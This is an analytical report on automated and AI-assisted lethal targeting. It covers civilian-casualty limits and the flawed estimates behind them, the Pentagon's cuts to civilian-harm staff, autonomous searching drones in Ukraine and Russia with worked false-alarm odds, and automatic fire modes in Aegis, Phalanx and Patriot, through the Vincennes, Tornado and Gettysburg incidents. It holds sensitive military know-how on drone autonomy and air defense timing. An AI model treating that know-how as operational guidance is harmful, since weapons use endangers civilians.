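If the report is correct, the number of civilian deaths allowed in killing a junior operative was two thirds of the American figure for bin Laden. Whoever set that limit decided once, for thousands of strikes, how many civilian deaths were morally acceptable. The same limit would apply to a man about to fire a rocket and to one who had stopped fighting months earlier but was still on the list, although killing the second man would bring little or no military advantage.

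An allowance of 20 civilian deaths per strike permits up to 20,000 deaths in 1,000 strikes, though the actual number could be far lower. No officer has to approve that total, because each one approves at most 20 deaths at a time. If one in ten of the people flagged is not a militant, as Lavender's reported error rate suggests, 100 of those strikes would bring no military advantage. They could kill up to 2,100 civilians, including the 100 men wrongly flagged.

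### When the estimates are wrong

A limit on predicted deaths restrains an army only if the predictions are accurate. Suppose a program underestimates the number of people in buildings by 30 percent, and deaths rise in proportion to the number of people inside. The limit is two predicted deaths per strike, and commanders approve 500 strikes at that limit. The predicted total is 1,000 deaths, but about 1,430 people die (1,000 ÷ 0.7). Accurate estimates would have been nearly three deaths per strike, putting all 500 over the limit.

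Strikes can kill more civilians than predicted even when a program's estimates are right on average. Suppose 1,000 proposed strikes would each kill three civilians, and the program predicts two deaths for half of them and four for the other half. The average prediction is three, but a limit of two predicted deaths per strike would allow only the 500 strikes that the program underestimated. The predicted total for those strikes is 1,000 deaths, and the actual total is 1,500. An army that tests its program on all proposed strikes would find no bias, so it also needs to check what happened in the strikes it carried out.

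Large errors do occur. In March 2017, an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul, Iraq. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

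Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets for the Pentagon in 2003 and later investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that planners had used old Iraqi census figures. He has since worked with an American university on using phone data to show when people are in an area. He also said the military never checks its predictions against actual deaths, because it stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. A Pentagon spokesman replied that so many things affect civilian casualties that it is generally impractical to measure how well one tool works. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said predicted and actual harm differ.

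The spokesman has a point about measuring lives saved, since nobody knows how many people would have died without the tool. Comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths is much simpler, at least where investigators can reach the site. It could also help commanders. Defense Daily notes that correcting overestimates would let them carry out some attacks they now avoid needlessly.

### The staff who supply and check the numbers

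Until 2025 the Pentagon had a program that could have done much of this work. The Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm in 2022, after the mistaken strike in Kabul and a New York Times investigation into airstrikes. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on the program, at regional commands and at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Their job was to map where civilians live and move, check risks before attacks, and find out afterwards what had gone wrong. Former staff say they would also have updated the no-strike list for Iran before the war.

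Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection program in 2025. The Pentagon had asked its top commanders about three options: cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping one small central office, or closing the program (Central Florida Public Media, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, 2026). Every commander it polled opposed the cuts (Rose and Allam, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026). The program's center went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. It still exists partly because formally closing it requires congressional approval (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though ProPublica says the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the war with Iran.

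In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* adds that the inspector general found violations of department policy and federal law.

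The Pentagon also stopped work on a database of civilian harm, which could have shown whether estimates tend to be too low. The same month, Admiral Cooper said he knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran. The Intercept reports that the center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the one at Minab. If nobody finds out how many people died, a program that underestimates deaths by 30 percent can go uncorrected.

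Even the number of civilians killed is disputed. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting its attacks on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars collected reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in Yemen alone that spring. If planners had predicted 150 deaths for the whole year, their estimate would look almost exactly right by the Pentagon's count, but it would be at least 74 deaths too low if the Yemen reports are accurate.

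Critics of the program argue that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. These arguments might be a good reason to limit the advisers' power to delay urgent strikes. They are a much weaker reason to stop collecting data on who lives near a target or how many people an earlier strike killed, since commanders' own estimates depend on those data. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the program.

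## Drones that strike without an operator

An officer who approves a planned strike normally knows which building or vehicle the weapon will hit. Some drones now take off with a looser order, such as to attack any tank they find in a given area. Armed forces reached this stage by handing the pilot's tasks to software one at a time, largely because the radio link between pilot and drone often fails before the drone reaches its target.

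### From remote control to search

A pilot flies the simplest kind of attack drone by radio or through a fiber-optic cable, watching video from its camera until it hits. If the target is a truck and a child walks up to it in the last few seconds, the pilot can still turn the drone away.

Some drones steer themselves to a target once the pilot has marked it on the screen, even if the video link breaks. This is called "last mile" guidance. By January 2026, both Russia and Ukraine had drones that could complete the final seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian software recognizes targets in combat from an average of about a kilometer away. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds, so if the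 link breaks at the start, the drone hits 36 seconds after the pilot last saw the scene.

A searching drone flies to an area without a target marked in advance. Its software compares the camera images with the classes of object it was trained to recognize, such as "military truck", and the drone attacks something that matches. Nobody on the attacking side may ever have seen that particular truck. Many of these drones are loitering munitions, which wait over an area and destroy themselves when they hit a target. If such a drone sends back no pictures and accepts no orders, the human is "out of the loop" and cannot monitor or stop the attack.

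| Type of drone | What a person chooses | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely flown | The target, the approach and the moment of impact | Helps keep the drone steady |
| Finishes an attack | The target, shortly before impact | Follows the target and steers to it |
| Searches an area | The area, the duration and the class of target | Picks a target and attacks it |

Some drones fall between these types. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military*, relaying a 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew toward a Russian position people had chosen, while software on the drones communicated to set the time of the strike. A drone can also have more than one mode, so its type may depend on how someone sets it before a flight.

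### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

Jammers block the radio signals between drone and pilot. They are often close to the troops and vehicles they protect, so the pilot is most likely to lose the video feed as the drone nears its target. Software on board can guide the drone without that link. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that forces often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

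These figures come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone manufacturers, who have a financial interest in reporting high success rates. A drone counted as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of its target, whether or not the target was the right one.

Pilots are also scarce. Manual flying takes many hours to learn, whereas soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. Pilots have also become prime targets (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Ukraine faces a much larger army and is running out of soldiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defense minister until the summer of 2026, wants robots and drones to do the fighting whenever possible (NV,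 *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* describes two soldiers on a break in Kyiv who asked Fedorov for a photo. To them, a drone that needs no pilot means one less reason to be near the front.

Last-mile guidance can already cope with jamming around the target, provided that the pilot has a clear picture for long enough to mark it. It doesn't help if jamming covers the whole route or if the target is beyond the range of the link. It also doesn't let one soldier send out thirty drones at once, because somebody still has to mark thirty targets. An army that wants to overcome these limits has a strong incentive to let the drones search for targets themselves.

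### The odds of hitting something harmless first

Before a searching drone takes off, a person still chooses where it will search, for how long and for what. These choices largely determine how likely it is to attack the wrong thing.

Suppose a recognition program wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless objects, and a drone passes 200 of them before it reaches a real target. The program has a 0.995 chance of correctly ignoring each object, so the chance that it ignores all 200 is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. There is therefore about a 63 percent chance that it flags a harmless object before the drone reaches the target, and if nobody can intervene, the drone will attack that object.

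The result depends on what is in the area as well as on the program:

| Harmless objects passed before a real target | Chance of a false alarm first, at a 0.5% error rate | At a 0.05% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5% | about 0.5% |
| 200 | about 63% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | about 39% |

To reduce the risk of a mistaken strike to 1 percent when a drone passes 200 harmless objects, its program could wrongly flag only about one such object in 20,000. False-alarm rates for the drones that Russia and Ukraine use do not seem to be public.

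A drone that fails to recognize a tank is more likely to attack something harmless, because it flies on past more harmless objects. Suppose the program recognizes half of the real targets, which is more than the Ukrainian drone maker Matviyuk estimated. If the drone passes 200 harmless objects before each real target and the search has no time limit, the chance that it attacks something harmless first rises to about 78 percent.

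A time limit on the search reduces the risk of a false alarm. If the drone passes 20 harmless objects a minute, it passes 200 in ten minutes. Limiting the search to two minutes cuts the number to 40 and the chance of a false alarm to about 18 percent, although the drone will also find fewer tanks. Having an operator check each flagged object can reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by as much. If the operator rejects four out of five false alarms, only 0.1 percent of harmless objects lead to an attack, so the chance of at least one mistaken attack over 200 objects is also about 18 percent. But this check needs a working link, and the lack of one is a main reason for using the drone.

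Errors are correlated in practice, although the calculation treats them as independent. A program that confuses one model of tractor with an armored vehicle may make the mistake repeatedly over farmland at harvest time and almost never over a forest. Ten drones with the same software may all dive at the same tractor. And if the tanks left an hour ago, there is no real target, so any attack will be a mistake.

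### An empty front line and a town

A commander who knows what is in an area may need to choose only the area, the time and the class of target, not each individual target. Suppose reconnaissance has just shown a column of tanks crossing an open field, with no houses or roads nearby, and the commander orders drones to search that field for tanks for the next five minutes. The commander doesn't know which tank each drone will hit, but that hardly matters, because the commander would have approved an attack on any of them.

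This suggests testing such an order by asking whether the commander would approve an attack on any object of that class, anywhere in the area, at any moment of the search. The answer may well be yes in open country, but it is almost always no in a town. A truck outside a barracks may be a good target when an identical one outside a bakery is not, and a military truck that was alone when the drone took off may be next to a school bus ten minutes later.

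Staff also estimate civilian harm from the buildings around a target. If nobody knows which truck the drone will hit, staff don't know which buildings to count. They could assume the drone will strike wherever in the area it would harm the most civilians, but in a town this would usually rule out the strike.

The type of target matters almost as much as the place. A tank's shape is good evidence that it is military, even if it doesn't always show whose it is. A person's shape shows much less, because a figure in a trench could be a soldier about to fire, a medic, a wounded man or one of the commander's own troops.

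So the law protects some people even on a front line without civilians. They include soldiers who surrender, and in Ukraine some surrender to drones. CSIS opens its study with a Russian prisoner who had seen only drones on the battlefield until he gave himself up. A pilot watching the video can recognize raised hands and hold off. A program that only detects people will flag a surrendering soldier as readily as a fighting one, unless its developers have trained it to tell them apart. That would be hard to do from blurred video of frightened people, some of whom have their hands on their heads because of the noise.

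A person who orders a drone to attack only tanks in an empty field can have real control over who dies, but they have much less control if they order it to attack people, even in the same field.

### What is known about actual attacks

Four cases come up most often in arguments about whether drones have already done this. The evidence for them varies a lot.

The earliest reported case is from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces of the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating enemy convoys the year before with drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. It didn't report that a Kargu-2 had picked its own target in those attacks, or killed anyone while doing so, though many news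 stories described this as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The head of the Turkish manufacturer said that the weapon could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The Kargu-2 was clearly in Libya, but there is little evidence of how it was used.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent ten drones toward Russian positions near Bakhmut around mid-2024, in what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without any human input. Kokhanovskyy said nobody could see the drones' video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that operators later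 flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

If Kokhanovskyy is right, these were the first known killings by drones that chose their own targets. But his statements are still the only evidence, and Kyiv has not confirmed them. He spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, and as a supplier of drone technology he has an interest in showing that it works. However, if he were inventing a result, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and one truck from ten drones. As he describes it, the attack relied only on the choice of area to separate soldiers from everyone else.

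Russia first used the V2U, a loitering munition, in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Ukraine's military intelligence service says the V2U can search for and select targets with AI (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*). By May, Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected captured ones. He also reported that seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and at people in a market.

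The wreckage is good evidence of what the V2U can do, but weaker evidence that the drones chose their own targets at the market, because a pilot can also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone network. Long War Journal adds that if the drones did choose these targets, their software may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or Russia may have programmed them to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use such vehicles. These explanations imply very different things about blame. Better software might fix a recognition failure, but if somebody chose "car" as a target class, the software did what its users wanted.

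The OECD database entry *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* lists six Ukrainian news articles from September 2025 reporting that the V2U had begun to fly with no communication link. At least three of the headlines name Beskrestnov, by his nickname "Flash", as the source, so the articles add little independent evidence.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case, also the most recent, occurred on July 6, 2026, when a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a university student. The New York Times reported in August that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and that software was to pick the exact point to hit, most likely a propane tank.

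Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports why Ukrainian officials and drone experts thought nobody was flying the Russian drones it describes. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six were flying in a group, and none was sending radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside, with stored images of the terrain and code that they said showed which objects the drones were looking for.

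The missing antennas and the radio silence make it very likely that the drones had no pilot. They don't show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. Whether software chose the target depends on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones from the attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the computers. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

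*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) describes a strike that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. The strike is compatible with the view that nobody has confirmed the use of an autonomous weapon directly against people, since the drone was apparently looking for tanks of gas and killed people who were near them.

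The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been bad navigation, so the case is a poor example of a machine mistaking a civilian for a soldier. The drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and hit a wall. If it had worked as planned, it would have hit a propane tank at a gas station in a city and could have killed more people. Local officials told Kramer that Russia was testing the drones on pumps and propane tanks as well as on military recruitment centers. People made the worst decision before takeoff, when they chose the place and the type of target.

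A pilot might still have seen people running and turned away. But having a person in charge protects civilians only if that person wants to spare them. Kramer counts the three among thousands of Ukrainian civilians killed in Russian airstrikes, and people chose the targets in most of those strikes.

Russia has other weapons of this type. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* mentions the Geran-4, a drone unveiled in 2026 that finds and strikes targets on its own. BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* reports a Ukrainian intelligence claim about a new air-launched missile that can circle over an area and choose what to hit. Neither article describes an attack in which either weapon chose its own target.

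### What Ukrainian makers and units say they do

The Ukrainian weapons makers' industry council told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026, for *Рік до війни без людей?*, that in most combat systems a commander or operator makes the decision to fire, while the algorithm does the heavy calculation and finds the targets. Dmytro Sofyna, who runs the AI company Winstars.AI, said that onboard recognition and guidance make a drone far less dependent on satellite navigation or a constant link. He also expected reaction times to become several times shorter as algorithms take on steps between detecting a target and acting.

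Ukraine's official position on autonomous drones is unclear. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, says that the defense ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stage, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of an attack. That is almost certainly wrong, because last-mile guidance uses AI in that stage, and Meduza reports that the Ukrainian and Russian armies both use it on a large scale.

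Fedorov told The New York Times in July that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no deaths from those attacks. The ministry's rules may make an exception for tests, or the tests may have gone beyond what the rules allow. A test against real targets in occupied territory is hard to distinguish from ordinary use, and it could harm people who live there.

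Keeping an operator in charge also means less if the operator can't see what the software detects. A remark quoted in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) praises the software for spotting a target a kilometer away and putting a box around it when the operator may not see the target. This helps with finding camouflaged vehicles, but an operator who approves the box at that distance relies entirely on the software's identification of a tank. Flying closer before approving would help, as long as the link holds. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to AI. That goes too far for a pilot who marks a tank in plain view, but it describes approval of a distant box quite well.

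Developers seem most comfortable with full automation against other drones. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022, so an interceptor hunting Russian attack drones passes few harmless aircraft. If it passes two, a program that mistakes 0.5 percent of harmless aircraft for targets has about a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. Ukrainian aircraft would still be at risk, and debris can kill people on the ground, but nobody is aboard the intended target. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that fully automated interceptors did not exist yet, according to deputy defense minister Yuriy Myronenko, though some devices had part of the technology. Azhnyuk, a manufacturer, thought there could be thousands by the end of 2026. The BBC found Ukrainian developers cautious about defenses that rely entirely on AI.

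Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI center at Ukraine's defense ministry, called AI a matter of survival in the Associated Press article *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. That pressure makes it doubtful that current practice will last. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judges that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. President Zelensky has warned that AI may be making battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

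Outsiders can't easily check what either army does now. Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera that both sides claim to keep a person involved in the decision, and that it is impossible to find out how far this is true (reprinted by Dominican Republic Post as *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, 2026). Investigators may find that a captured drone's software could choose a target, but without a record of the flight they can't tell whether a pilot had marked one before the link was lost.

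## Warship combat systems that can fire by themselves

Warships had weapons that could fire without an operator's order long before drones could search for tanks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces automated air defense to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, when Japanese pilots crashed their planes into American ships, and then to the fear of atomic attack from the air. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists three American defenses that can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot: the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system, and the Army's Patriot missile batteries.

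### From radar echo to launch

A naval combat system is the set of computers that links a warship's sensors, operators and weapons. Aegis is the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers. Its main radar can search, follow objects and guide missiles at the same time, and it can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

A single radar echo could come from a missile, a wave or a flock of birds. The computer therefore checks whether later echoes appear where a moving object would be by then. If two echoes are 600 meters and two seconds apart, the object may be flying at 300 meters a second. When enough echoes fit such movement, the computer opens a track.

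Aegis then labels the track using the object's position, height, speed and course, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water, according to Montgomery's paper for the Naval War College, *Trust in the Machine* (2019). It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The labels can be wrong, partly because rough weather and nearby coasts can create false contacts and hide real ones. The radar's error rate is classified.

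The system ranks threats largely by how soon each could hit the ship. A missile 40 kilometers away that flies at 1,000 meters a second will arrive in 40 seconds. One that is 20 kilometers away and flies at 300 meters a second will take 67 seconds, so the more distant missile is more urgent. The system then picks a weapon for each threat, calculates where an interceptor could meet it, and either recommends a launch or carries it out.

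### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic fire

In manual mode, an operator picks the track, chooses the weapon and orders the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the software does everything up to the launch, which an operator must approve. In automatic mode, the software fires at any track that meets conditions the crew entered earlier, while operators watch and can stop it.

Aegis crews enter these conditions as if-then rules called "doctrine statements". A simplified one might read: if an object in the air is within 25 kilometers, below 100 meters, faster than 250 meters a second, heading for the ship and not answering IFF, then fire. Crews write the rules before a deployment, based on known threats in the region, and should update them when the ship moves to another region.

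Montgomery reports that the Navy always keeps a person in the process and normally requires human permission to fire. A physical key switch can also disable the missile launchers. Operators told Montgomery that the decision to kill belongs to the captain. They also said they didn't trust Aegis enough to let it fire by itself, partly because they didn't fully understand how its many rules interact. That is a good reason for caution, because two rules that each look sensible may together cover an aircraft that nobody meant to target.

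The Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20-millimeter gun with its own radars, is a last resort against missiles that get past the ship's other defenses. It too can either wait for an operator or open fire by itself. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the last 1.5 kilometers to the ship in five seconds, so an operator who has to decide in that time will probably be too late. But the gun classifies objects by how they move. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an incoming missile, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*.

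### How many seconds a crew has

The main argument for automatic fire is that people are too slow. Many anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. The radar can detect a missile at a distance of up to roughly 4.12 × (√a + √m) kilometers, where *a* is the height of the antenna and *m* the height of the missile, both in meters. For an antenna at 15 meters and a missile at 5, the limit is about 25 kilometers.

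| Distance at which the crew first sees the missile | Time to impact at 300 meters a second | Time to impact at 1,000 meters a second |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 83 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 100 km | 5.6 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 324 km | 18 minutes | 5.4 minutes |

The crew can't spend all of this time deciding, because an interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose either missile appears at 25 kilometers, the crew takes 20 seconds to decide, and the interceptor averages 900 meters a second. The interceptor would meet the slower missile about 14 kilometers from the ship, which leaves time for another try. It would meet the faster one only 2.4 kilometers away, so the crew would have almost no time to respond to a miss. If eight of the slower missiles appear together and each takes ten seconds of the captain's attention, the decisions alone take 80 of the 83 seconds.

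Montgomery imagines an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea, with Aegis set to wait for permission to fire. By the time the crew hears the call to battle stations, the incoming missiles are less than five seconds away. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop." He added that Aegis could in theory operate fully autonomously, and that how much autonomy it has in practice depends on how much its crews trust it. Lockheed Martin has an interest in that trust, but the short warning time supports Calabrese's claim for fast missiles that appear late.

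The last row of the table shows that crews sometimes have much longer. It uses the distance at which an American radar plane over the Red Sea reported three possible cruise missiles in December 2024. With 18 minutes, a crew can call other ships, compare radars and check the flight schedule, so automatic fire would be of little benefit.

Mistakes can also have worse consequences in peacetime. Montgomery acknowledges that an accidental launch near the Chinese reef could start a war. A ship already under attack risks less by firing. Montgomery still concludes that relying on people to compensate for an untrusted machine is becoming more dangerous as missiles get faster.

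### The Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis tracked the airliner largely correctly and recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending toward the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the *Vincennes* destroyed it and killed everyone on board.

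The Navy's investigators thought that an operator had probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft at the airfield and linked it to the airliner. They also described "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack fit the evidence to that expectation. The equipment made this easier because operators had to compare successive heights to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes that analysts have cited problems with the user interface of the time, along with stress, timing and confusion.

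A system following the automatic rule in the earlier example would not have fired at Flight 655, because the plane was thousands of meters too high. In this case, it would have been safer than the crew. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the system would also not have fired at a real fighter at that height, or at a missile that climbs and then dives. A captain who widened the rule to cover those threats would put airliners at risk again.

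### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a land-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, describes how Patriot's software mistook two British Tornado jets for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The jets were returning to a base in Kuwait on March 22, and the crew of the Patriot battery guarding the base fired in self-defense. The lead jet landed safely, but both crew members of the second died.

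American investigators thought the jet's IFF was probably not working. British investigators also blamed the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement and poor training. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. Shukla argues that a deliberate pause might have let the system correct the label or let the crew check it by other means. Nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area, so waiting would probably have been safe.

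In a second case, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the radar. No one was hurt, and Montgomery quotes another pilot as saying, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." In a third case, Patriot missiles killed an American Navy pilot, Nathan White. Operators then received orders not to use the fully automatic modes.

The large number of friendly aircraft made these errors more likely. During the first 30 days of the war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software had misclassified one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile engaged. Its designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would be genuine.

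People also contributed to these errors. The Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Thomas Ricks reported in 2004, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that military investigators attributed White's death to operators at two Patriot batteries. Shukla quotes a platoon leader who complained that the unrealistic training exercises had too much going on at once, "so all it trains you to do is just react."

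### How the Gettysburg shot down an American jet

In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air and missile defense for a group of warships led by the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The carrier entered the Red Sea on December 14 to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, and the *Gettysburg* joined it four days later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

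The ship's equipment was also failing. Shukla reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the week before the accident, and that commanders were not told of five more in the last five hours. The ship repeatedly lost Link 16, the data link through which friendly aircraft report their positions. It also had known problems with Cooperative Engagement Capability, another network, which shares detailed radar data between ships and aircraft.

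On December 21, the *Truman*'s jets attacked Houthi positions for the first time. The cruiser's crew had not helped plan the operation and had only a few printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for defensive fighters. Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defense. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he had called his superiors to object.

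Late that night, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning from a refueling mission. The cruiser's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift that had just taken over didn't know about the IFF fault. The crew had also reduced radar coverage so that a helicopter could land safely, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew came to believe they were cruise missiles.

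The missing IFF replies were weak evidence of a threat that night, but the new shift had no way of knowing this. Suppose there are 20 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile nearby. If IFF misses one friendly aircraft in 100, a silent object has about an 83 percent chance of being the missile. If a fault makes IFF miss half of them, about ten friendly aircraft will be silent, and the chance falls to about 9 percent. A crew that also believes every friendly plane has landed will see no innocent explanation for the silence.

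According to Shukla's timeline, the ship's crew detected the two tracks at 11:23 p.m. Greenwich time and announced the first shot a minute later. They fired at the second jet about 40 seconds after that. The first jet was preparing to land, at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, or about 150 meters a second. Its crew had turned off their electronic warfare equipment, as usual before landing, and at first thought the missile was meant for a Houthi drone. They survived by ejecting just before it hit.

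The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile turning toward them. The pilot had a hand on the ejection handle and said, "Give it one more second." The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor burned out. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly jet but didn't fire at it.

Several people could have stopped the cruiser from firing on friendly jets. Air Force Times reports that a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the cruiser had reported a missile, and that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle for the admiral gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should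 have prevented the second shot.

The group used "command by negation", under which a captain may act unless a superior objects. This resembles having a human on the loop, with the captain in the place of the machine. The superiors had the authority to intervene, but they took too long to use it in a fight whose two shots came less than a minute apart. Someone supervising an automatic system could have the same problem and even less time.

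### The captain and the software repairs

The Navy released a 152-page report on the accident on December 4, 2025, with many names and conclusions blacked out. Its investigators wrote that the captain's decision to shoot was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels across the group had enough information and time to prevent it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that the crew didn't challenge the mistake strongly enough.

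The finding about time makes the speed of missile warfare a weaker explanation for the accident. On the day of the shootdown, Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi fire had previously left sailors just seconds to decide. The *Gettysburg*'s crew seem to have acted as if they too had only seconds, although they could have checked.

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account of the technical failures. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy published its report. According to Eyer, Aegis blocks a missile launch if the target gives a valid friendly reply, and at least one operator had received such a reply from the jet. The crew then lost track of the jet while the radar was restricted, and mislabeled it when it reappeared. Another operator recognized the jet's radar signal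 but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer.

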